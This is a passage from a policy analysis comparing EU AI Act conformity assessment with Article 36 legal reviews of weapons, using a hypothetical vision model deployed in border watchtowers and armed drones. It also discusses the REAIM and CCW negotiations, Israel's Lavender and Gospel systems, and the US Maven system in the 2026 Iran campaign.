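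The Pentagon's response shows how competition can weaken such a refusal. On 27 February it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, barring it from doing business with military contractors, and signed a deal with OpenAI the same day. OpenAI's limits also differed from Anthropic's. Its national security chief said the contract confined the models to cloud services, which would keep them out of weapons hardware. Luke Barnes, a research scientist at New York University quoted by Hiebert, warned that rewarding the first company to cross an ethical line "starts a race to the bottom". Armstrong and colleagues' result for five teams illustrates the same worry if the teams are suppliers rather than countries.

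Supporters of testing also argue that it speeds adoption, because commanders will sooner use a system they have good reason to trust. The September memorandum is consistent with this, since one service's completed test can shorten another's approval, but none of the American documents measures the effect. Testing may be a good way to earn trust, but an army under pressure can adopt a system without testing it. Officers may also use software heavily without checking it closely, as the report on Israel's use of Lavender suggests.

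### The February summit on responsible military AI

Rivalry has also affected what governments will agree on. The Netherlands and South Korea lead summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, governments could endorse a non-binding declaration of 20 principles. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, lists principles including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, and robust testing and training. States would also share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security".

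Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed the declaration there, and the United States and China were not among them. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, still without either country. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that this was the first of the three summit documents that neither superpower supported. Both had endorsed the 2023 document, and the United States had endorsed the 2024 one.

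The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each wants responsible limits but fears accepting them while its adversaries do not. The two teams in the model are in the same position. But Brekelmans said that Russia's and China's speed made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use, and that "the two go hand-in-hand".

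Rivalry was only one reason so few countries signed. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate, and RSIS mentions the dispute over Greenland. Yasmin Afina, a United Nations researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

Ukraine signed, although it was fighting Russia and had more reason than almost any other country to field weapons quickly. A government at war evidently did not find the principles too burdensome. Signing a non-binding text requires little of a government, and it does not show that Ukraine tests its systems thoroughly. But because signing requires so little, it is harder to explain the American and Chinese refusals by military necessity alone. Just Security reports that Kenya plans to host the fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

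### The November decision in Geneva

Binding rules would put the rivals under more pressure. The main talks on autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, explain that a group of government experts had until the end of 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft.

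A year later, diplomats told Reuters that the American position was hardening. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that Washington preferred something closer to guidelines than a treaty because, it said, the law of war already provided a framework. Russia, India and Turkey took a similar view. In Geneva, then, the United States relied on the first camp's argument and not on the race that Trump and Hegseth describe to their own officials. Rivalry is still a plausible reason for the American position, since the two arguments lead to the same policy and a government can hold both.

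The convention's members met again from 16 November to decide what to do next. About 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday, the proposal had become a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. Supporters then offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

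At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft would have committed states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. On 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years, but did not decide whether it would be binding.

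Løvold, who regards the outcome as a failure, says that Russia and the United States both got what they wanted because either can still veto a binding text, though his account of the last night mainly describes Russian objections. The agreement does commit the members to start drafting, which the experts' previous mandate had not clearly done. It may lead to a binding protocol if the governments that oppose one change their minds.

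States that want binding rules sooner could negotiate them outside the convention. Bruun and colleagues mention the United Nations General Assembly, which does not need consensus, and the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which governments concluded outside the United Nations. A treaty made that way would not need American or Russian consent, but it would not bind either country without it. Its members would have to decide how cautious they could safely be while the most heavily armed states remained free to be less cautious.

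## Whether weapons review tests what civilian assessment tests

Defenders of the exclusions assume that a weapons review covers the important part of what the EU AI Act would check, and critics assume it does not. The hypothetical company's vision model is a useful test case because the border force's version falls under the Act and the armed drone needs a weapons review. Each procedure would find defects that the other would probably miss, and both could miss others.

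### From classification to accuracy

The company first has to decide whether its border system is high-risk. Software can qualify either by being a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that needs outside assessment under its own EU safety law, or by having a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring, credit, policing and border control. The watchtower software has one of the listed purposes.

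A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The provider must write down its reasons before selling the system, and must also register it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment to the Act, shortened the registration form for these cases, but national authorities can still ask for the written reasons. The company would struggle to use this exception, since guards go after people in response to its alerts.

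The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), reproduced in AGORA's public database of AI laws, sets out the main requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15, beginning with risk management. The company must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably predictable misuse. It must then reduce them, test the system against measures it chose beforehand, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For the watchtowers, the risks include the model missing a child crossing a river in winter, and guards using the alerts to turn people back before they can ask for asylum.

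The rules on data require training and test images that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The company has to consider whom the border force will use the system on and where. If the company photographed only adults in daylight, it also needs pictures of children and pictures taken at night. It must also look for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination. The July amendment lets more companies and users process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards.

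Before the sale, the company must write technical documentation that shows how the system meets the requirements. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form. The system must also record events automatically while it runs, and the company and the border force must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Human oversight depends partly on the system's design, which must let a guard understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on its output), ignore or override an alert, and stop the system. The company's instructions must state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs on particular groups of people.

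Finally, the system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which includes resisting images that someone has altered to fool it. The Act sets no minimum level. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) explains that legislators deliberately left many requirements broad so that standards bodies could work out the details. Those standards are late, so for now the law does not tell a company whether 96 per cent accuracy is enough for a watchtower.

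### Most providers assess themselves

In the EU, high-risk AI for most of the uses in Annex III can go on sale without an independent inspector's approval. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, which reproduces the rules on conformity assessment, providers in seven of the annex's eight areas, including border control, policing, hiring and education, must use "internal control", a procedure without an outside body.

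According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the company verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product, without anyone else having to run the model on any images.

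The remaining area is biometrics, which includes face recognition and emotion recognition. A provider of these systems may assess them itself only if it has fully applied official standards or specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation authorised by a government to carry out assessments. So if the company added face recognition to its watchtowers before the standards were ready, it could not approve that function itself. Because the customer is a border force, the public authority that supervises such systems would do the assessment instead of a notified body.

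An outside assessment of this kind is much more thorough. The European Commission's *Annex 7* gives the notified body full access to the training, validation and testing data when its work requires this, and allows it to demand more evidence or further tests. An assessor could therefore discover that a face recognition system's test images came from the same few people as its training images. A company that assesses its own watchtowers could make the same mistake and never find out.

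AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law. That procedure often involves an outside body, but some laws let manufacturers assess themselves if they apply the official standards. The July amendment confirms that adding high-risk AI does not remove this option. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but it must first consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether there are enough notified bodies.

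The Act also lets a national authority permit the use of a system before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons of public security or to protect life and health. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using the system before they ask for permission. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. An assessment can come too late to help in an emergency, as supporters of lighter military review argue, but the Act shows that legislators can allow for emergencies without excluding a whole sector.

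### What the border force must do, and what happens later

The border force must also assess the towers' effect on fundamental rights before it first uses them. It has to describe how and how often it will use them, whom they are likely to affect, what harm they might do, how staff will oversee the towers, and what it will do if the harm occurs. It sends the results to the national supervisory authority but does not need the authority's approval.

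According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, except when they use AI in critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of such services. Companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must carry out the assessment too. An ordinary employer that buys software to screen job applicants does not have to, although that software is high-risk.

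The July amendment saves the border force time by letting it refer to relevant parts of a data protection assessment it has already done. But this could also tempt officials to consider only privacy in the rights assessment. A data protection assessment might cover in detail how long the force keeps images but barely address children the cameras fail to detect.

The company and the border force must then register. Most of the EU's database of high-risk systems will be public, but the European Commission's *Article 49* puts police, migration and border systems in a secure section that the public cannot see. *Annex II*, from the European civil liberties monitor Statewatch, marks the details that providers of these systems may leave out, including the description of the system's data and logic and the instructions for use. A journalist will therefore not be able to learn from the register how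 well the watchtowers detect children.

Once the towers are running, the company has to collect information on how they perform. It must report serious incidents to the authorities, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights law. It normally has 15 days to report, or 10 for a death. These reports show regulators how the system behaves in conditions that nobody thought to test before sale.

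A company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. Each member state decides how far its regulators can fine public authorities, so a border force that uses the towers improperly may face no fine.

### When the duties begin

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The European Union blamed the delay on late standards and on member states that had not set up their authorities in time.

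Some systems can go unassessed for even longer. If the company sells its first watchtower system in November 2027, it can keep selling identical ones after the duties begin without assessing them, provided it does not significantly change the design. Because the buyer is a public authority, this grace period ends on 2 August 2030. For unchanged systems sold to private buyers, it has no end date.

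Critics who say that border towers are assessed while drones are not are therefore describing law that does not yet apply. Article 36, however, already binds the army if its state is a party to Additional Protocol I. The comparison below assumes that both sets of duties apply.

### Two American comparisons

The United States has a stronger outside check for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides devices, including software, into three classes by risk. Companies can sell most low-risk devices without prior review. For a moderate-risk device, a company usually has to persuade the FDA that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For the riskiest devices, the company must supply evidence of safety and effectiveness, normally from clinical trials. When the FDA's permission is required, the company cannot sell the device until the FDA grants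 it.

If the company adapted its vision model to mark possible fractures in X-rays, FDA reviewers would probably have to examine its test results before any American hospital could buy it. The review is limited, since reviewers rely heavily on tests the company has run. The FDA has also authorised most of its more than 1,000 AI devices by comparison with an older device, a route that often requires no clinical trial. But someone outside the company still examines the evidence and can refuse authorisation, which does not happen before the sale of a European watchtower.

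American medical law also requires review of some decision-support software even though a person makes the final choice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that only advises a doctor can avoid FDA review if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently check the basis for its advice. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exception. A similar rule for armed forces would require outside approval for a model that ranks vehicles in a drone feed, even if an officer made the final decision to strike.

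Since 2022, a company has been able to ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to a device along with the device itself. The plan describes what the company will change and how it will test the result. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused. The FDA publishes these reports in a searchable database.

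The American review of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, is much harder to describe. President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI in June 2026. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". The administration had not published its framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. The term suggests that companies need the government's agreement in practice, even though no statute requires it.

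Conner lists basic questions outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Security agencies were already helping to test such models. In November 2024, the Commerce Department's AI institute set up a taskforce on national security risks with members from the Pentagon, the National Security Agency, and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. Nobody can tell from published documents how large a role these agencies have in the new framework or what a model must do to pass.

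Congress could replace this arrangement with a public one. In early December 2026, Transformer, a news site about AI policy, compared three major proposals, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.

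A regulator that approved a general-purpose model under one of these bills might not know that an army would later use it to rank targets, so someone would still have to review that use. Because of the current framework's secrecy, civilian AI review can also be as hidden from the public as a weapons review, which weakens a common contrast between the two sectors.

### The two procedures side by side

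The table answers the five questions from the first section for the company's two customers.

| Question | EU assessment of the border system | Weapons review of the armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Is review compulsory before use? | Yes, from 2 December 2027, with a grace period to August 2030 for older designs | Yes, already, for members of Additional Protocol I; the United States and Israel review weapons without accepting that Article 36 binds them |
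| Who does it? | The company assesses the software; the border force assesses its effect on rights | The state that wants the drone, by whatever procedure it chooses |
| Against what standard? | Set requirements on risks, data, documents, logs, oversight, accuracy and security | All international law that binds the state, with no set list of technical tests |
| Who sees the result? | Supervisory authorities; the register entry is not public | Usually only the government, which often classifies it |
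| What follows if the system fails? | Correction, withdrawal from the market or a fine for the company | Limits on use or rejection; the treaty sets no fine and creates no regulator |

The third row matters most here. The EU's requirements specify what an assessor must look at but leave open how good the result must be. Article 36 requires a reviewer to determine whether using the weapon would be unlawful, but doesn't specify what to look at. A careful assessor and a careful reviewer could run many of the same tests, but careless ones would get different results, because the assessor would at least have a list of documents to produce.

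### A model that misses children

Suppose the model finds 98 per cent of adults in its images but only 60 per cent of children, because its training images contained few children. The company tests it on 950 adults and 50 children. The model finds 931 adults and 30 children, or 96 per cent of everyone, and this overall figure does not show that it misses 40 per cent of children.

At the border, this model might fail to notice a child in a freezing river. The EU procedure should catch the defect, since the company must check whether its data represents the people the cameras will watch and consider risks to people under 18. If it follows those rules, it will separate the results by age. But the company assesses its own system. If it were in a hurry, it could write "96 per cent" in its documentation, and no outsider would have to examine the results behind that figure before the sale.

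In the drone, the same model might help officers estimate how many people are near a target. In a schoolyard with 5 adults and 40 children, it would detect about 29 of the 45 people. A commander who relied on that count would underestimate the civilian harm when deciding whether an attack was proportionate, as the law of war requires.

A weapons reviewer who understands how the makers trained the model, as Buchan expects reviewers to, could find the problem. But Article 36 doesn't require a reviewer to ask for separate results for children. A lawyer who asked only how often the model mistakes civilians for fighters might see an excellent score and approve the drone. The EU's rules on data would have prompted the lawyer to ask about children specifically.

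### A missing log

Now suppose a programming mistake stops the system from recording which images led to an alert, but the model works as well as before. The EU procedure can easily catch this defect, because the Act requires automatic logs and the company has to check its documentation against that requirement. If the company misses it, the border force may notice when it tries to keep the logs.

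The weapons reviewer has less reason to object, because a missing log does not make a drone's use unlawful. A drone without logs can still attack only lawful targets. But if it later destroys a farm truck full of civilians, investigators will not be able to find out whether the model labelled the truck as military, the operator overruled the model, or someone fed false signals to the drone's sensors. They may also fail to prevent another such strike.

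A reviewer could make logging a condition of approval because a state has to investigate possible war crimes. But Article 36 does not require logging, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether to insist on it. The civilian procedure is therefore clearly stricter about records.

### An unlawful use

The positions reverse if the software works perfectly but the customer plans to use it illegally. Suppose the border force plans to use the alerts to intercept people and push them back across the border before they can ask for asylum. The company's conformity assessment mainly tests whether the software meets the Act's requirements for its stated purpose, flagging human presence. The company should consider foreseeable misuse, but it may know very little about the force's plans.

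Listing a use as high-risk does not make it lawful. Annex III, as Springlex (2024) reproduces it, covers border systems only "in so far as their use is permitted" under other EU or national law. The rights assessment is the best chance to catch a plan to push people back, because the border force has to describe how it will use the towers and whom it could harm. But the officials behind such a plan may also fill in the form. An authority that reads it can investigate, though the force does not have to wait for its answer.

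The army's lawyers start from the planned use. If the army wants the drone to attack everyone in enemy uniform, the lawyers should ask how the drone will recognise soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. If it cannot, they can forbid that use or, where an operator could tell the difference, require one to confirm each target. A provider assessing the drone under the EU AI Act would find no rule about wounded soldiers.

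The border system would also benefit from such a review. A lawyer reviewing the watchtowers by the standard Article 36 sets for weapons would have to consider any international law that binds the state, including refugee law, and could restrict or prohibit their use before they were switched on. In this respect, the EU requires a weaker check for border towers than international law does for weapons.

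### A change after approval

The European Commission says a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Similarly, Buchan reads Article 36 as requiring a new review after a material change. Either rule would probably apply if the company gave the watchtowers face recognition or the army let a surveillance drone fire on its own.

The EU has an exception for systems that keep learning after the sale. Changes that the provider describes in advance and includes in its first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. For example, the company could specify that the towers will adjust to the local landscape and set limits on how far their accuracy may shift. This resembles the FDA's approved plans, except that no outsider has to approve the company's plan.

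An army could use the same idea to save time. Its reviewers could approve in advance how engineers may retrain a drone's model and which tests the model must pass afterwards. This would suit expected changes, such as a move from summer to winter, but would work less well for a surprise like the tyres on the tanks, because the reviewers could not have chosen the right tests beforehand.

The procedures differ more when the software stays the same and its surroundings change. If refugees start using a different kind of boat, the watchtowers may become less accurate. The company has a duty to monitor them, which should reveal the problem, and a death would trigger a report. Under Buchan's reading of Article 36, the army would not need a new review, because the drone itself has not changed. A state that followed Australia's approach would still keep monitoring it.

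### Where the procedures overlap and what neither tests

Weapons review and civilian assessment overlap most on accuracy, predictability and security. A model that cannot tell a bus from a troop carrier, or that a hacker can easily fool, should fail both, at least if the weapons review is of the expanded kind. Defenders of the exclusions have a fair point here, since a second assessment of the same test results might add little.

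They have a weaker case on data, records, monitoring and incident reports, which the EU AI Act requires and Article 36 does not mention. The Act also covers harms that break no law of war. Software that wrongly sends the same family back for questioning at every checkpoint harms them, but a weapons reviewer would have little to say about it even if the software were part of a weapon.

Weapons review is stricter than civilian assessment about lawful use, and it covers more kinds of technology. Hermanns and colleagues interpret the Act as excluding traditional software that follows rules written entirely by people, even when it is complex and risky to use. A weapon that attacks anything emitting a certain radar signal might contain no AI under that definition, but it would still need a weapons review.

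Neither procedure tests much of how people interact with the software. The EU requires a design that lets guards override the system, and a weapons reviewer can insist on human control. But neither the Act nor Article 36 requires a trial that counts how many wrong alerts tired people accept when they use the system at its expected pace. Such a trial might be the best way to find out whether human oversight works. For most Annex III systems and most weapons, neither procedure requires anyone independent of both the maker and the user to repeat the tests.

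The exclusion can also deprive the weapons reviewer of evidence. Suppose the border force buys the hospital's car-park software and converts it for its watchtowers, which makes the force responsible for the new high-risk system. Under the July amendment, the European Union requires the original company to hand over the necessary documents, disclose known limitations and "failure modes", and provide access for testing. The company is exempt only if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its software into a high-risk system. An army that converts the same software for a drone has no right to any of this under the Act, and has to negotiate for the information in its contract.

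## How many states review weapons, and whether they review targeting software

A weapons review can replace a civilian assessment only if states carry it out. More than 170 states have accepted the duty in Article 36 to determine whether a new weapon would be lawful to use, but experts know of fewer than 20 that do. Even those states may not review the software that proposes targets, because some governments do not think the duty covers it.

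### Where the figure of 20 comes from

In 2026, Buchan repeated the figure from the 2019 article in The Strategist. The article gives no source for it and doesn't list the countries, but says that in the Asia-Pacific region only Australia and New Zealand were on record as reviewing weapons.

The figure is older than that article. In *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, Boulanin (2015) put the number of states with a review procedure at 12 to 15, out of the 174 then party to the Protocol. SIPRI's press statement about the report gave the number as "fewer than 20". In the ICRC's *Legal review of new weapons* (2016), Gilles Giacca, an ICRC legal adviser, estimated that 15 to 20 states conducted their own reviews.

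These estimates measure slightly different things. Boulanin counted states with a review procedure, while Giacca and The Strategist counted states that carry out reviews, and a state can have a procedure that it seldom uses. Giacca also gave the United States as an example among the 174 states that had ratified the Protocol, but the United States has not ratified it. The wide ranges suggest that experts counted the states they had heard about rather than surveying every party.

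The best evidence for individual countries is the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017). The researchers sent governments a questionnaire and described the procedures of nine countries: the United States, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands. Giacca named Australia and Buchan includes Israel, which brings the total to 11. China and Russia both belong to the Protocol, but neither is in the compendium.

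Buchan still relied on a seven-year-old article, so there is probably no better count, though the number may have risen since then. The UK government (2016) reported that fourteen states took part in a forum on weapons review in 2015. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts from eight states attended a meeting on the subject in Sydney in 2024. Afina, in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, reports that states at five regional meetings in 2025 described good practices in several areas, including legal review. But attending such meetings does not show that a state conducts reviews.

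The parties to the Protocol are much easier to count, because a United Nations report (2024) lists them by name. Nobody is required to keep a similar list of the states that review weapons. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) pointed out that there is no international oversight of compliance with the article, and that states need not show their reviews to anyone.

### Why "not known to review" differs from "does not review"

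Researchers would list a country as "not known to review" whether it reviewed weapons privately or not at all. Suppose two small countries buy the same armed drone from abroad. In the first, a legal officer in the defence ministry checks the drone against the law of war and files a memo that nobody outside the ministry reads. That country may well have complied with Article 36, since Buchan thinks a single official can carry out a review. The second country has not complied, because its officials signed the contract after reading the manufacturer's brochure and assuming that the exporting country had dealt with the law.

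Boulanin writes that the vast majority of states have no review procedure, but his evidence is that only 12 to 15 are known to have one. Others could have a procedure that isn't known. Buchan writes more cautiously that many parties "probably" do not meet their obligation.

There are good reasons to think he is right. Giacca said that many states rely on manufacturers' information and other countries' reviews, as the second country does in the example. Boulanin suggests several explanations. Some governments may not know about or understand the duty, and others may lack money, lawyers or technical experts. A state without an arms industry may trust its suppliers to have checked already. The cost of testing is a particular obstacle for AI, because a state that buys finished systems may have no staff able to test them.

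The true number of states that review weapons is probably higher than the known number, but it would have to be many times higher for most parties to be complying. A government that conducts reviews has some reason to say so, since it can describe its procedure without revealing any results.

The number of states known to review weapons can also make compliance look better than it is, because it includes states that have reviewed some weapons but missed others. According to Boulanin, Sweden was carrying out two or three reviews a year in 2015. He does not report how many new weapons Sweden was buying or developing, so it is unclear whether that was enough.

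### What the published procedures reveal

In the states that describe their procedures, a weapons review can be thorough. Belgium's commission has six permanent members, including a military doctor. It always asks for the manufacturer's technical description and may run its own tests. German reviewers normally receive a statement of the weapon's reliability and any risks that remain when soldiers use it as intended. For a targeting system, that statement could include error rates.

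The Dutch procedure provides the best evidence that reviews have an effect. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, by 2017 the Dutch reviewers had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions, and those conditions bound the whole armed forces. The Dutch ministry kept restricting its own purchases, which is evidence against the suspicion that ministries simply approve whatever they want to buy.

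If Dutch reviewers are going to reject a weapon, they tell the requesting office early so that it can withdraw the request or propose another weapon. Formal rejections are therefore a poor measure of how strict the reviewers are, because counting them misses these cases.

States differ on whether the result of a weapons review is binding. The Dutch defence minister makes the final decision, which the armed forces must follow. Belgium's commission only advises the chief of defence, who usually follows its advice. Germany's legal assessment is binding unless overruled.

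Sweden has the most independent review process of these four. Its reviewing body is separate from the government and the armed forces, and all the agencies concerned must report their weapon projects to it. The body cannot block a project, but it must report to the government every year, and anyone can ask to see its unclassified documents. In Belgium and the Netherlands, only officials who need the records can see them. States could therefore make weapons review more open than it usually is while keeping sensitive results secret.

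All these descriptions come from the governments themselves. They cover who reviews a weapon and what documents the reviewers receive, but not how thoroughly they examined any particular AI system. Most date from 2017 or earlier, before armed forces began to use large language models.

### Two states outside the treaty

Buchan knows of only two states outside the Protocol that conduct weapons reviews, the United States and Israel. Both treat the reviews as policy or good practice rather than a duty under Article 36.

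Either government could stop reviewing a class of weapons without breaking Article 36, though doing so might break the Geneva Conventions. Each can also decide for itself what needs a review, and other countries cannot use the Protocol to ask how it decides.

A state that reviews weapons as a matter of policy may do more than one that is bound by the treaty and ignores it. The United States has a formal review procedure, while most parties to the Protocol have none that is publicly known, so joining the treaty is evidently a poor guide to whether a government employs lawyers to review weapons. However, a government can abandon a policy whenever it wants.

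### Whether software that finds targets needs a review

Article 36 covers "means" of warfare as well as weapons, so decision-support software may need a review even if it only gives people information and is not itself a weapon. Buchan defines a means of warfare by its direct effect on a force's ability to attack. Boulanin is more specific about surveillance systems, saying they need a review if they collect and process information that armed forces use in targeting.

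Buchan applies this definition to three systems that Israel used in Gaza. He counts Gospel as a means of warfare because it helps officers find targets, even though they could reject any building it proposes.

Lavender proposes people as targets, including suspected low-ranking members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. After analysts and intelligence officers approve a name, other officers plan the attack and choose its time, place and munition. At least three groups of people are therefore involved between Lavender's output and a strike, but Buchan still considers Lavender a means of warfare because the process begins with its list.

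Israel often pairs Lavender with Where's Daddy?, a system that tracks people the army already wants to attack until they reach their homes. According to Buchan, the rationale is that striking people at home is more effective than striking them in tunnels or bunkers. If that is correct, the system affects the army's ability to attack, even though it identifies no new targets and a person still decides whether to strike.

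The three systems would raise different questions in a review. A lawyer reviewing Lavender would want to know how often it marks civilians and whether the analysts' check catches those mistakes. For Gospel, the lawyer might ask how the system is updated when a building is no longer in military use. Where's Daddy? could be perfectly accurate and still lead to strikes that kill whole families, so the lawyer would have to consider how the army plans to use it.

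Buchan's conclusion describes what a party to the Protocol would have to do with such systems, and Israel is not a party. Buchan's definition is also harder to apply to software that does not propose targets. Suppose the hypothetical company's vision model only counts the people near a target that officers have already chosen. Boulanin's test would probably cover the model, because officers use the count in targeting. Whether Buchan's definition covers it is less clear, because a high count might lead the officers to call off the attack.

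National procedures also differ on this point. The table uses the wording reported by Boulanin, by Boulanin and Verbruggen, and by Buchan. The last column is an inference from that wording, and some of these rules may have changed since.

| State | What its lawyers review | Would that include software like Gospel? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (2017) | Weapons, and objects that directly influence offensive or defensive capabilities | Probably |
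| Sweden (2015) | All types of weapons, and new military means and methods of warfare | Probably |
| Netherlands (2017) | Any instrument intended to cause harm or damage, without strict definitions | Unclear |
| Belgium (2017) | Weapons designed to put people or equipment out of action; "means" falls under the same definition | Doubtful |
| United States | Weapons and weapon systems only | Probably not, unless the software is part of a weapon |

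The American practice is the narrowest in the table. According to Buchan, the United States reviews weapons but not means and methods of warfare more generally. A 1979 US Army regulation defined a weapon system as only the weapon and those of its components that directly injure people or damage property. Under that definition, a missile's warhead needs a review, but software that recommends where to send the missile probably does not.

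An American lawyer might still examine such software for other reasons, such as to advise a commander on a particular attack. But the lawyer would judge one target at a time, often quickly, and might not learn how often the software is wrong.

In their Lieber Institute article, Goussac and Liivoja argue that the need for review should depend on the functions a system performs and whether international law regulates them, rather than on definitions. Since the law of war regulates the choice of targets, their approach would cover Gospel, Lavender and most similar software, whatever a state calls it. This seems the better rule for AI, because a targeting error can kill the same people whether it occurs in a missile or in software at a headquarters.

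### The Maven Smart System in Iran

The most relevant American system is the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform made by Palantir. It analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets (Hudson 2026, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*). In March 2026 the Pentagon gave it long-term status as a "program of record". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that an army corps using Maven once needed 20 people for targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003.

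The United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that American forces were using AI. He said the tools could reduce work that had taken hours or days to seconds, but that people would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop noted that he did not identify any specific system. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in May that American forces had used one such system, Maven, to conduct strikes on "13,000 targets in 38 days".

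Central Command gave similar totals of 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to the peace research website Vision of Humanity. Stanley's figures average about 342 targets a day, or one every four minutes. This fits an estimate by the think tank CSIS, cited by Al-Monitor (2026), that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven.

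These numbers do not show how long anyone spent on a target. Many teams could have worked at once, and planners had probably chosen some of the first day's targets long before. Stanley also did not say what Maven did in each strike. It might have found the target, recommended a munition, or only helped to coordinate the aircraft.

Press and research accounts give Maven a larger role. Hudson writes that it supported almost all of the American strikes. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) says that American forces used it to help identify targets. Human Rights Watch adds that they reportedly used it with a commercial language model to help choose munitions. CSET attributes its account of Maven's part in the campaign to media reports. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when Al-Monitor asked how well the system had performed.

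### The disputed link to civilian deaths

On the first day of the campaign, American forces hit a school in Minab whose building had once been part of a military complex, according to media reports that Al-Monitor summarises. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This is one engineer's opinion and does not establish what part, if any, Maven played.

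The building's history suggests that an old intelligence record may still have listed it as military, though nobody has shown publicly that such a record caused the strike. Officers relying on that record could have made the mistake without any AI. Software using the same record could have repeated the error and passed it to officers who had less time to notice it. A lawyer reviewing such software in advance could have required it to display the age of each record, or to request recent images before proposing a building as a target.

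Others blame the way people used the software. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said commanders use targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. If these accounts are right, a review that tested only the software would have missed the main problem.

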